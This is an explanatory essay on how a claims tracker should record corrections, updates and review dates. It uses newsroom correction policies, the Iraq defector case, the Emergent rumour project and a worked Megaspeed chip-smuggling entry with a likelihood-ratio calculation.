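News organisations' policies require them to admit factual errors, but the details differ. The Associated Press requires the word "correction" and doesn't let staff use softer words such as "clarifies" or "recasts" to hide a mistake. Reuters tells its journalists not to bury a correction in a later story, and commonly reissues the original story with a line explaining the correction. The *New York Times* separates corrections of fact from editors' notes, which deal with broader failings such as unfairness or thin sourcing. PolitiFact's editors can reconsider a rating after a serious mistake, and when it withdrew its rating of the laboratory claim about COVID-19, it kept the old article available with an explanation.

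PolitiFact's approach is the most useful for a tracker, because readers can see both the old verdict and the reason for abandoning it. Wikipedia goes further by keeping every version of an article, with the date and the editor's name or IP address. But its editors don't have to explain a change, and a reader may need to search hundreds of versions to find the relevant one.

All the newsroom policies apply only when a journalist printed something wrong. "Nvidia said its visits found no diversion" is still an accurate sentence, so no policy requires a correction, but readers of that story need to know about the boxes. A tracker therefore needs separate rules for *updates*, which add later evidence, and *corrections*, which admit the editor's own mistakes. If it uses one word for both, editors will seem to have made a mistake whenever new evidence appears.

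A correction does little good if the people relying on the original claim don't see it. In May 2002 the Defense Intelligence Agency warned that an Iraqi defector, introduced by an exile group, had fabricated information. People who relied on his earlier report missed the warning, and his account of mobile biological laboratories contributed to the October 2002 estimate on Iraq's weapons and to Colin Powell's United Nations speech in February 2003. An editor should therefore attach a correction to the old entry and to every entry that depends on it, rather than file it separately.

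### What a record needs

A label should show the date when the editor last judged the evidence, which may be much later than the date of the event. Readers should be able to see earlier versions so they can score them and tell whether an editor has quietly rewritten a bad call. Each change needs a reason specific enough for a reader to check and dispute, such as "prosecutors named Megaspeed in an indictment" rather than "updated to reflect new developments."

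The record should also link to original documents. The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026) includes a machine-written summary stating that Nvidia asked for sales records in 2025. According to the joint statement, Commerce investigators asked Nvidia for those records. An editor who copied the summary would have wrongly recorded that Nvidia was investigating its customer, when Nvidia was itself being questioned.

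For Megaspeed, an entry that meets these requirements could read:

As of 9 December 2026, it is very likely (80–95 per cent) that Megaspeed helped move restricted Nvidia chips to China. Confidence is moderate because import records and an indictment support the claim, but no court has tested the evidence. Prosecutors make the allegation in *United States v. Liaw*, 26 Cr. 100, but have not charged Megaspeed, which says its business is lawful. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and Shao and Chang are fugitives. The label rose from "unlikely" to "likely" in December 2025, after Bloomberg found that imports exceeded the chips Nvidia had seen. It did not change in March 2026, when prosecutors charged three men over Super Micro servers without naming Megaspeed, or in October 2026, when Sun pleaded guilty, because nothing reported about the plea concerned Megaspeed. It rose to "very likely" on 8 December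 2026, after prosecutors named Megaspeed in an indictment. The next review is due on 9 June 2027, or at the start of Liaw's trial if that comes first.

Many readers will wonder why such dramatic news did not change the label, and the two short "no change" lines explain why. They also make it harder for an editor to claim later to have seen the connection all along.

### Claims that nobody follows up

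Most claims never go to trial. In 2014 the journalist Craig Silverman, then a fellow at Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism, set up Emergent, a website that tracked rumours in the news. Its staff marked each rumour true, false or unverified, and recorded whether each article about it supported the rumour, disputed it or only repeated it. William Ferreira and Andreas Vlachos (2016) built a data set from 300 of the rumours and 2,595 articles. About 48 per cent of the articles supported the rumour they covered, 15 per cent disputed it and 37 per cent only repeated it.

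Silverman's 2015 report on the project found that headlines often stated as fact what the text beneath them hedged. Among a handful of rumours that had been resolved, only about half of the outlets that had covered one later told readers the outcome. The sample was small, and many of the rumours were viral oddities that newsrooms had little reason to revisit, but the pattern also appears in serious reporting. In a 2004 note on its coverage of Iraq before the war, the *New York Times* admitted that it had displayed alarming claims prominently, had sometimes buried the articles that questioned them, and in some cases had published no follow-up at all.

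Emergent stopped adding rumours long ago. Any label it left at "unverified" reflects what its staff knew roughly ten years ago, but it may look current to someone who finds the page today.

A tracker can prevent this by giving every open claim a review date. On that date the editor checks court records, looks for new reporting and asks the parties again, then records the result even if nothing has changed. After, say, two reviews without news, the editor can mark the claim "dormant" and print the date of the last evidence. The claim keeps its likelihood rating, because "dormant" only describes the state of the search.

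A lack of new evidence can make a claim less likely, but only if a true claim would probably have produced more evidence by now. If *c* is the chance that confirmation would have appeared if the claim were true, and *d* is the chance that a disproof would have appeared if it were false, the likelihood ratio when neither has appeared is (1 − *c*) ÷ (1 − *d*). For a smuggling claim that prosecutors are actively pursuing, *c* might be 40 per cent over a year and *d* 10 per cent. The ratio is then 0.67, which lowers a claim at 67 per cent to 57 per cent. For the claim that the American military used Claude in the Maduro raid, both chances might be 5 per cent, because the records are classified whether or not the claim is true. The ratio is then 1, so the passage of time gives no reason to change the label.
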